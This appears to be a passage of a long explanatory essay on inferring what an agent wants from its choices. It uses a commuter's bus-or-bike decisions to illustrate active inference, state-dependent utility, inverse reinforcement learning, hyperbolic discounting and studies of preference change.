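Ortega and Braun base the cost on physics. Squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log $p$. They argue that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two states follows the same formula, with different conversion factors. This explains where the logarithm comes from, but it isn't evidence that a commuter's thinking has that cost. The 2011 paper leaves the link to computing time and memory for future work. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making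 with prior beliefs* (2021) applies the same term to economics, where it represents the cost of acquiring information.

### Preferences as predictions

In control as inference, a framework in reinforcement learning, the modeller reaches the same formula by working out what an agent probably did, given that things went well. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) explains that the modeller adds a yes-or-no variable for whether a step was optimal and sets the probability of "yes" to $e^{r(s,a)}$. For this to be a probability, rewards have to be zero or negative. If a ride has a reward of 0 and a bus trip has a reward of −0.41, every ride counts as optimal, and so do about two bus trips in three. If Ana chose between them at random and we kept only the optimal days, about 60% of those days would be rides.

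This becomes trickier when outcomes depend on luck. If Ana's bus takes 20 or 50 minutes, equally often, fast buses will be overrepresented among the days that went well, and a forecast based on those days would overrate the bus. Millidge and colleagues say that modellers usually prevent this by assuming that the agent can influence events only through its actions. Without this assumption, policies tend to be risk-seeking.

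In active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, an agent's predictions of what it will observe are biased towards what it prefers, and it acts to make them come true. There is no separate variable for reward. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, the prior probability of each final outcome is a softmax of its return. If Ana's prior gives arriving on time a probability of 0.9 and arriving late 0.1, being on time is worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 more to her than being late, however often she is actually late. Her choices also depend on how likely each option is to get her there on time.

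That second ingredient is essential. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* considers a naive version in which the agent draws a goal from its preferred outcomes and infers the action that would have led to it. Suppose Ana would love to arrive in 15 minutes, which happens on one bus trip in a thousand and never on a ride. Whenever she drew that goal she would take the bus, because the method accounts for how desirable a goal is but not how achievable. Active inference instead scores each plan by its likely outcomes and by the information it would provide. Millidge and colleagues find that control as inference lacks this information term. An observer who ignores the term could mistake a trip Ana took to learn about the bus for evidence that she likes it.

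*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) learns such a prior from behaviour. It uses an expert's record to estimate how probable each observation is given the one before, treats these probabilities as the expert's preferences, and builds a reward from them. This helps when nobody can write the preferences down, a difficulty the paper describes as a common limitation of earlier work. But it brings back the traffic problem, because if the method learned from Ana's bus trips, it would infer that she likes sitting in jams. It should work better with an expert who controls most of what they observe.

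Some proponents of active inference say that desires are predictions. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires should lead an agent to change the world to fit them. In the theory, an agent acts on a prediction instead of revising it when the prediction has high precision, meaning a high weight relative to the evidence. But a prediction with enough weight to move your hand to a cup would also stop you noticing that your hand isn't there yet, and people do monitor and correct such movements as they make them. Expectations and desires can also conflict, as when Ana sits on a stuck bus expecting to be late but wanting to be on time. Yon and colleagues also point to people with addictions, who may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

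The philosopher Colin Klein has raised a related problem. If a starving animal only wants to reduce its prediction errors, it could stop predicting that it will eat. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, reply that some predictions, which they call "first priors", have priority over others. One example is the prediction that body temperature will stay between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. When reality deviates from a first prior, the animal acts. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, partly because precision can represent the strength of a desire.

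The reply explains why the animal looks for food, but it does so by protecting certain predictions from evidence, which is much of what Yon and colleagues mean by a desire. They accept that a theory could restore the distinction between beliefs and desires by separating predictions about the world from predictions about actions. Either way, the observer has to know which predictions are protected.

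Kiverstein and colleagues also count habits, such as drinking coffee in the morning, among the first priors. On this view, Ana's years of cycling are part of what she wants. In Ortega and Braun's formula, those years are instead part of the default, which the observer removes before inferring what she wants.

### Utility as a cumulative distribution

In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas connects utility with probability without relying on how often anything happens. He sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. When outcomes are ranked from worst to best, their utilities rise from 0 to 1 like a cumulative probability distribution, and the steps between them sum to 1 as probabilities do. For a continuous outcome such as arrival time, he calls the slope of this curve the utility density.

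Suppose Ana prefers cycling to a clear bus trip and a clear bus trip to a jammed one. She is also indifferent between a guaranteed clear trip and a gamble with a 70% chance of cycling and a 30% chance of a jammed trip. If cycling has utility 1 and a jammed trip has utility 0, a clear trip has utility 0.7, however often she cycles. An observer who can't ask her about gambles would have to watch her make choices between gambles.

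A preference prior peaks at the outcome a person likes most, while a utility density peaks where a small change in the outcome matters most. If Ana only cares about getting to work by nine, her utility density is a spike at nine, even though she likes arriving at half past eight just as much.

If the observer knows only Ana's ranking, Abbas recommends equal steps in utility from each outcome to the next, by analogy with giving equal probabilities to outcomes we know nothing about. The utilities then depend on which outcomes are listed. A clear bus trip has a utility of 0.5 when it sits between a jam and cycling, but 0.67 if we add walking between the jam and the clear trip.

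| Translation | What the observer needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Utility as log-probability | Frequencies of events, a unit, and knowledge of which events the agent controls | When common events are unwanted |
| Default times exponential utility, including control as inference | Choice frequencies, the default and $\beta$ | When a habit has changed but the observer keeps the old default |
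| Preference prior in active inference | Observations from an agent who mostly gets what she wants, and her forecasts for each action | When she often gets what she doesn't want, or acts to gain information |
| Normalised utility as a cumulative distribution | A complete ranking, and choices between gambles | When the list of outcomes changes, or has only two entries, which always get 0 and 1 however strong the preference |

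## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

Ana has to decide how to travel before she knows whether it will rain. Suppose she gives rain a 20% chance, and cycling is worth 3 less to her than the bus if it rains and 2 more if it stays dry. Her expected gain from cycling is

$$0.2 \times (-3) + 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0$$

Now suppose she gives rain a 50% chance, but minds it less (−1.2) and enjoys a dry ride more (+3.2). The gain is 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 3.2, which is again −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0. Her choice depends on each probability multiplied by its utility, and these products are the same in both accounts. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, she cycles on 73% of days either way.

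The rise from 60% to 90% may therefore not reflect any change in what Ana wants. If a dry ride is worth 2.5 more than the bus and a wet one 3 less, a fall in her expected chance of rain from 38% to about 5% would produce both figures. If a dry ride were worth only 2 more, a change in belief could not explain the whole rise, because even certainty of dry weather would bring the figure to just 88%. But the observer doesn't know her utilities any better than her beliefs, and so can't tell which case applies.

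The two accounts predict different behaviour once Ana's information changes. Suppose she reads a forecast of rain that she trusts completely. If a wet ride lowers her utility by 3, she will cycle on 5% of such days, and if it lowers it by 1.2, on 23%. The observer could use those days to work out which account is right, but only if she chooses as consistently in the rain as at other times. If she always took the better option, she would take the bus in both cases, and the observer could not distinguish the two accounts.

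Economists want to separate beliefs from preferences because they have to predict how people will behave in new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. To determine beliefs, economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's probabilities match the real frequencies. If it rained on a fifth of days, they assume Ana believes the chance of rain is 20%.

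Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes the same assumption by using the true transition probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes them as given when it works out which rewards fit softmax behaviour. If Ana expects rain half the time and the observer assumes 20%, he will mistake her pessimism for a strong dislike of getting wet and infer a reward of −3 for getting wet instead of −1.2.

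### Utility that depends on the state

The observer could try to learn Ana's beliefs by offering her bets on the weather. Suppose she is indifferent between getting €10 if it rains and €2.50 if it stays dry. She seems to think dry weather is four times as likely as rain, which gives rain a 20% chance. But this inference assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in any weather. She might instead think rain has a 50% chance and value a euro four times as much on dry days, when she can stop for an ice cream on the way home.

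More bets wouldn't help. Let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ her utility for outcome $x$ in that state. The observer can choose any other probabilities $q(s)$, as long as they are positive wherever $p(s)$ is, and rescale the utilities to match:

$$u'(s,x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)$$

Then $q(s)\,u'(s,x) = p(s)\,u(s,x)$ in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. In Ana's case the factor is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather, so −3 becomes −1.2 and +2 becomes +3.2. Economists call a utility that varies with the state in this way "state-dependent".

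In 1971 Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derived both probabilities and utilities from choices. Aumann imagined a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather win $100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean nothing to him if she died. Someone who saw only his bets would conclude that he thought she would probably survive.

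Savage avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If its value seems to depend on the state, we can describe the outcome more fully, so that "cycling" becomes "arriving soaked" or "arriving dry". But his theory also requires acts that lead to the same outcome in every state, so Ana would have to say how much she'd like a ride that left her soaked on a sunny day. Savage replied to Aumann that he could imagine the wife dying medically and then being restored to her husband in good health.

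Even when an agent's choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, they don't show that her utility is the same in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrate this with an agent who bets on exchange rates and can win dollars or yen. A dollar and a yen can't both keep the same value when the rate between them changes. Two observers who see the same bets will therefore infer different probabilities if one assumes that the dollar's value is constant and the other assumes that the yen's is.

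One way to separate beliefs from wants is to study a wider range of choices. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the agent makes observations and then chooses actions together with bets on the effects of those actions. Her choices can then reveal which bets keep her utility constant across those effects. For example, if an insurance payment exactly made up for a puncture, Ana would no longer check her tyres to avoid one. By finding that payment, an observer would learn how much money offsets a puncture, without first assuming that a euro is worth the same to her with and without one. But the observer would need to know how she ranks far more combinations of actions and bets than her commute offers. Joyce (1999) instead takes both probability and preference as basic, so the theory doesn't have to derive beliefs from preferences alone.

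### Ranking pieces of news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions as pieces of news. Ana might be gladder to learn that it will stay dry than that it will rain. *A note on the scaling of desirability* (Schwarz) gives the value of "A or B", when A and B exclude each other, as the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives the corresponding condition on rankings. If A is better than B, then "A or B" lies between them. Its position depends on how likely A and B each are, so we can learn something about Ana's beliefs from her ranking.

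It doesn't determine them, however. If probabilities $P$ and values $V$ fit a ranking, so do

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(cV(X)+d\big), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{aV(X)+b}{cV(X)+d}$$

for any numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that meet three conditions. $ad - bc$ must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order. $cV(X)+d$ must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, so that no probability becomes negative. And it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.

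Suppose Ana gives dry weather a probability of 0.5, and values news of dry weather at 1 and news of rain at −1. Take $c = 0.5$, $d = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

| News | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will stay dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| It will stay dry or rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It will rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1/0.5 = −2 |

The ranking stays the same, but Ana is now more confident of dry weather and dreads rain more. Varying $c$ between −1 and 1 can give dry weather any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The transformation works because $P$ and $P \times V$ both add up over mutually exclusive propositions, so $P'$ and $P' \times V'$, which are mixtures of them, do too. The wider the range of values, the less $c$ can vary. If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, $c$ has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

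The essay *probability is real and value is complex* represents each event as an arrow, an idea it credits to Scott Garrabrant. The arrow's horizontal component is the event's probability and its vertical component is probability times value, so its slope is the value. We can rotate all the arrows together without changing the agent's preferences, as long as they all stay on one side of some line through the origin.

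In the essay's example, a traveller must choose between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds he is in. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). He should go left. He should still go left if we rotate the arrows by 30 degrees, but going left is now evidence that he is in the second world. If he started out equally likely to take either path, the probability of the second world given that he goes left is 75%.

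The essay concludes that probability and utility mean nothing in isolation, and suggests treating a probability as how much the agent cares about what happens in a particular world, rather than as an estimate of whether that world is real. One reader objects in the comments that probabilities can be justified separately, through conditions for consistent belief. This objection seems right when we have evidence other than choices. For example, if Ana looks surprised when it rains, her surprise is evidence of what she expected.

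The observer could also exclude most rotations by assuming that Ana doesn't treat her own decision to cycle as a sign of dry weather. But Jeffrey's theory assumes that she can rank any two events, which the essay says might be "a little absurd". She can't choose the weather, so her commuting choices don't show whether she would rather have rain or sunshine. Without that information, her choices again fit the wider range of beliefs and desires that state-dependent utility allows.

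### Beliefs in asset prices

Financial markets have a similar problem. A contract that pays €1 in a slump may be expensive because investors think a slump is likely, or because they would badly need the euro if one came. In *The Recovery Theorem* (2015), Stephen Ross showed that prices alone can separate these explanations under certain assumptions. In his model, the price in state $i$ of a contract that pays €1 if the next state is $j$ is

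$$\pi_{ij} = \delta\,p_{ij}\,\frac{h_j}{h_i}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that investors give to the move from $i$ to $j$, $h_i$ is the value of an extra euro in state $i$, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. Writing $z_i$ for $1/h_i$ and adding over all next states gives

$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,z_j = \delta z_i$$

This makes $z$ an eigenvector of the table of prices, meaning that multiplying $z$ by the table only rescales it. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a table of positive prices has only one eigenvector, up to scale, whose entries are all positive. The prices therefore determine $\delta$, the relative values of a euro, and the probabilities.

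In a made-up market, a contract for €1 next period costs the following.

| Now | Pays in a boom | Pays in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | €0.64 | €0.32 |
| Slump | €0.20 | €0.40 |

If we read prices as probabilities, a slump has a one-in-three chance of following a boom. Ross's method instead gives a discount factor of 0.8, a euro worth twice as much in a slump, and only a 20% chance of a slump after a boom. Multiplying these gives the price in the table, 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32.

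Ross's method assumes that the current state alone determines the value of a euro. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) object in *Misspecified Recovery* that some shocks have permanent effects. For example, a slump may leave people poorer even after the next boom. Prices then contain another factor, which Ross's method counts as part of the probabilities. In the example, investors might give a slump only a 10% chance after a boom, but the lasting damage might double the value they place on a euro in that slump. The contract would still cost €0.32. Borovička and his co-authors argue that many standard models of asset prices include such a factor and that it can be large. So Ross, like Savage, gets a unique answer by assuming something about utility that the data used for the inference don't establish.

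### When the agent plans badly

Even an observer who knew exactly what Ana believed would have to assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, so watching her for longer can't help. They describe the person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of her rationality and biases.

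Suppose Ana always cycles when it is dry and always takes the bus when it rains. All of these accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Exercise and dry clothes | Sensibly |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does each day | She takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does each day | She takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |
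| Wet clothes and no exercise | She does what would be sensible if she wanted the opposite |

The second row shows that behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. A planner that ignores its input produces the same policy from every reward, so we could replace "nothing" with any other want. Helping Ana by acting on an inferred reward is therefore risky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

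Preferring the simplest account does little to rule out the strange ones, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any account that fits Ana can also generate her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three middle rows add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Even if the shortest description of Ana's behaviour uses her real wants and her real way of planning, a program for the second row can copy that description and label the result a fixed rule. The last row is the sensible account with two signs reversed, which adds very little to the program's length.

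A preference for simple explanations misleads the observer only if a sensible account of the agent is also clearly more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They argue that a sensible account would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people answer differently. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

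These arguments are plausible, but they don't show how large the difference is. The size matters because a simplicity prior usually halves an account's probability for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If reversing two signs adds a few bits, the observer might still favour the sensible account over its exact opposite. That wouldn't help if the account in the second row were much simpler than both.

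Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other ways to make the inference work. The observer could count a program's running time as well as its length, but following a fixed rule takes no longer than producing the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each of the three middle rows has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes those rows, but an account could still meet this requirement by treating Ana as a blind rule-follower in some states and as someone who wants exactly what she does in the others. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the last row, because reversing both signs leaves the two parts about equally complex.

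Another idea is that apparent biases were good ways of using limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved, so many apparent mistakes could be rational. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this idea would be extremely difficult to apply, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what helps them pass on their genes.

A more promising idea is to look at how the agent reaches decisions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has them. If we could read her decision program, we could see whether she had estimated the odds or studied his behaviour. But we would have to know that a variable called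 "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the variables in a brain aren't even named.

We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave. They call such assumptions normative. Human observers often agree about what someone wants, so if this argument is right, they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

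*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this problem with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable. Two accounts of what Ana wants may also make identical predictions, but they are not interchangeable for someone choosing a present for her. That person would buy a raincoat if the first account in the table were correct, but would have no reason to if the last one were.

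### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let observers learn the rest from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) had already shown how this might work in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their agents may have false beliefs and give in to temptation, but they tend to choose whatever seems better to them at the time, which excludes perverse planners.

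Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. A larger $k$ means more impatience. An agent that discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that it will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

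The observer sees an agent walk through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. He then uses Bayes's theorem to jointly infer the agent's utilities, her beliefs about which places are open, her impatience, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. Before seeing any walks, he treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

In one walk, the agent heads for a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch was closer to where she started. Someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch. The model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another walk, the agent takes a longer route to the café and avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may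 have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

The model can infer that an agent prefers the place she visits less often. After three walks, two to a doughnut shop and one to a café, it gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers the doughnut shop and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent favour the café rated possible explanations of the first or second walk. They rated yielding to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In the second experiment, 31 people wrote their own explanations of the first walk and 40 wrote explanations of the second, without any information about the agent's tastes or knowledge. The three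 best kinds of explanation were the same for people and the model, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked as more plausible than temptation for both. This suggests that people explain behaviour by temptation mainly when they already have a reason to think that someone wants something else.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% said the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the comparison is weak evidence. They give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and a standard calculation for 50 people gives a margin of about 14. The two percentages also measure different things, since 54% is the share of people who chose the café and 59% is the model's confidence in that answer.

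Neither the agent in the drawings nor the choosers in Jern and colleagues' study had real preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work. Newer methods still assume that people roughly pursue what they want. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intention behind a demonstration by treating the demonstrator as a planner with limited rationality. It expresses the intention as a short program, whereas many earlier methods chose from a fixed list of goals.

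Temptation could also explain Ana's commute. Suppose she values the effort of cycling at −2 in the morning and its benefit at 5 the next day, while the bus is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, she cycles on 60% of days if $k$ is 1.07 and on 90% if it is 0.19. She could want the same things in both seasons but be less impatient in autumn. We can't distinguish this from a greater liking for cycling using her daily choices alone, but other behaviour might help. If she lends her bus pass to a colleague every Sunday evening in spring, she probably expects to be tempted, since someone who just liked the bus on some mornings would keep the pass.

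## What counts as a change of preference

A person who gives in to temptation on some mornings and resists it on others may want the same things throughout. So before deciding whether Ana's preferences have changed, the observer needs to know what counts as a change. In a Markov decision process, the natural definition is a change in the reward function, meaning that the same action in the same state is now worth more or less to her than before.

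Whether a preference has changed depends on what the state includes. Ana takes a sandwich when she is hungry and refuses one when she is full. If hunger is part of the state, one fixed reward function covers both. But an observer could explain away any change of taste in the same way, by adding the date to the state and saying that Ana's reward function has always favoured cycling from this September onwards. A workable rule is to include a circumstance, such as hunger, only if it can recur and the old behaviour recurs with it, which excludes calendar dates.

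Several things other than a new taste could then explain Ana's 60% and 90%.

| What changed | Ana's version | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste | She has come to enjoy cycling | Restore the circumstances of spring and see whether she still rides as often |
| A need | A new desk job leaves her short of exercise | Watch her after a weekend of hiking |
| Options or prices | The bus fare has gone up | Look at days with a cheap fare |
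| Information | She has learned how slow the bus is | Watch her on a route she already knew well |
| Noise | Nothing, or only how consistently she chooses | Compare choices made close together |
| How far ahead she decides | In autumn she reserves a hire bike a week in advance | Make her decide on the morning itself |

A fixed preference can also concern the order of events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of a diner who wants dessert only after the main course. Someone who saw her refuse cake at noon and eat it at one o'clock might think she had acquired a taste for cake. If the state records whether she has had her main course, one fixed preference explains both choices. A group's preferences can also shift because its membership changes. More people in Ana's office may cycle this year because the office hired some cyclists.

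### Deciding early and deciding late

For the last row of the table, suppose the comfort of the bus is worth 4 to Ana and she feels it at once, while a ride is worth 6 but she feels the benefit a day later. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$.

| When she decides | Value of the bus | Value of the ride | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the morning | 4 | 6/2 = 3 | Bus |
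| A week ahead | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 | Ride |

Her rewards are the same in both rows. With exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting would multiply both values by the same factor, so she would make the same choice however early she decided.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a theory that makes hyperbolic discounting rational. A promised reward may fall through at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. The longer the promise survives, the lower the rate probably is, and averaging over the possible rates gives a hyperbolic curve. This explains why a day's delay matters less when it is far off, but not why people break their plans. If Ana's ride is still on offer after a week, she should have concluded that the risk is low. By the same formula, the extra day would then reduce the ride's value by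 only a ninth, to 5.3, and she would still prefer the ride to the bus. If she plans to ride and then takes the bus, she must be restarting the discounting each morning.

*Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2016) describes smokers who plan to quit but smoke again when the time comes. An observer who compared their plans with their behaviour could easily mistake the reversal for a change of preference.

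### Explaining behaviour with constant tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists never explain behaviour by changes in taste. They treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everybody, like the Rocky Mountains. They argue that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops searching for a change in prices or incomes that could explain it. They also point out that prices and incomes constrain an explanation, since people normally buy less of something when its price rises, whereas tastes could change in any direction.

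To make this work, Stigler and Becker assume that people want goods for what they can produce with them using time and skill, rather than for their own sake. The more good music a man hears, the more he tends to want. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the man's taste. On Stigler and Becker's account, he wanted "music appreciation" all along, and listening has trained his ear. If an hour of listening used to give him one unit of appreciation and now gives him two, each unit takes him half an hour instead of an hour, so he consumes more of it. Ana's months of cycling may likewise have made her fitter, so that she gets more pleasure from the same effort.

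Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use increases the amount of heroin needed for each unit of euphoria, so each unit costs more. Suppose a user takes 10 doses a week for 10 units of euphoria, until tolerance doubles the dose he needs for each unit. If he cuts back to 8 units, he takes 16 doses, but if he cuts back to 4, he takes only 8. His heroin use therefore grows only if his demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost. Stigler and Becker conclude that this weak response causes the addiction, not the other way round. They also predict that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption less for harmful addictions than for beneficial ones.

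Nobody observes "euphoric capital" directly, so an economist can make such an account fit by assuming whatever amount the behaviour requires. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof, and want readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. But some of these predictions are harder to test than they seem. For example, Stigler and Becker suggest using the response to price to tell whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial, but an economist who did this could no longer use the same response to test the theory. The account is more credible when someone can measure the hidden quantity separately, as doctors can with tolerance to a drug.

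Stigler and Becker also dismiss time preference, saying they know of no significant behaviour it helps explain. So they can't use the simplest explanation of why Ana reserves a bike on Sunday and wishes on Friday that she hadn't.

### Prices, tastes and tobacco

Explanations that rely on changes of taste are just as flexible. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, proved that if a person buys a different quantity of some good in every period, changes in her taste for that good alone can explain any record of purchases. They write her utility in period $t$ as

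$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \alpha_t\,q_1$$

Here $v$ is a fixed utility function over everything she buys, $q_1$ is the quantity of the good in question, and $\alpha_t$ raises or lowers the value of each unit. A fall in $\alpha_t$ has the same effect on her purchases as a price rise would have on someone with constant tastes, provided the budget is adjusted to match. Adams and colleagues call the price that would produce the same purchases the good's "virtual price". It equals $p_t - \alpha_t/\lambda_t$, where $p_t$ is the actual price and $\lambda_t$ is the value to her of an extra euro.

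A virtual price for pears can explain Ana's two weeks of fruit shopping, which no fixed utility function could. Pears cost €1 in the second week, but at any virtual price above €2, the first week's basket would have cost more than the one she bought, and the contradiction would disappear. So her purchases make sense if a pear was worth over €1 less to her than the week before, or equally if her taste for pears stayed the same and an apple was worth over €1 more.

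Some change of taste can always explain the purchases, so Adams and colleagues look for the smallest one. Among the values of $\alpha_t$ that make the purchases consistent, they choose those with the lowest sum of squares. They applied this method to British household surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000, following people who were 25 to 35 in 1980. They separated those who had left school by 15 from those who had stayed on, and divided each group into light, moderate and heavy smokers. Rising incomes can hide contradictions, so they estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money for its basket from two years before.

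Tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods, but the price rise alone could not explain any group's behaviour. Among moderate smokers, tobacco's estimated share of spending fell from 3.6% to 0.6% for the more educated and from 8.3% to 6.7% for the less educated. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated also had a significantly weaker taste for tobacco than the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not significant, and in several years the less educated showed no significant change of taste from 1980.

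These are the smallest changes that fit the data, so the real ones may have been larger. They also include the effects of new information, which do not count as changes of taste in the sense used here. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. A smoker who cut down for this reason may have had the same taste as before, but the method counts the effect as a change of taste. Because the surveys questioned different people each time, Adams and colleagues also had to assume that changes in taste and price did not alter the order of smokers within each education group, from lightest to heaviest.

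The effect of price is also hard to isolate. A government that raises a tax to discourage a habit usually has to argue against the habit in public, and the argument may also change behaviour. *Price Isn't Everything* reports evidence that allowing for such influences substantially reduces the estimated response to the tax itself.

### Moral choices that vary between sessions

Choices can also vary over a few days, with no prices involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions, at most three days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons came up twice in every session.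 Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, these participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time. This alone doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because under the softmax rule someone with fixed preferences would also sometimes depart from her usual answer. She would do so 6% of the time if the log-odds of that answer were 2.75, and 20% of the time if they were 1.39. She would also be least consistent on close comparisons, as the participants were.

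The timing of the changes is better evidence. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but constant noise would not produce one. They also identified participants who were below the median both in how consistently they answered repeated comparisons and in how well their models agreed. For these participants, models trained on one session had larger errors when predicting answers from sessions further away from it. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions.

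Individually trained models had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for those who were stable on both measures. This gap is less informative, because random answers are hard to predict whether or not tastes change.

It is also unclear what kind of change this was. Participants who gave consistent answers to the repeated comparisons came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues say the two are hard to tell apart from one person's choices alone, even over several sessions, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Someone designing a system to follow these preferences would want to keep a considered change and ignore one caused by tiredness. Since the patients were invented and the participants were laypeople, the results may not carry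 over to doctors making real decisions.

### A changing reward can fit any behaviour

There is a precise version of the claim that changes of taste can explain anything. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. An agent makes $T$ choices by the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, and $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the probability, always above zero, that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. The observer picks any function $\nu_t(s)$ he likes, as long as it is zero once the last step is over. Then the reward

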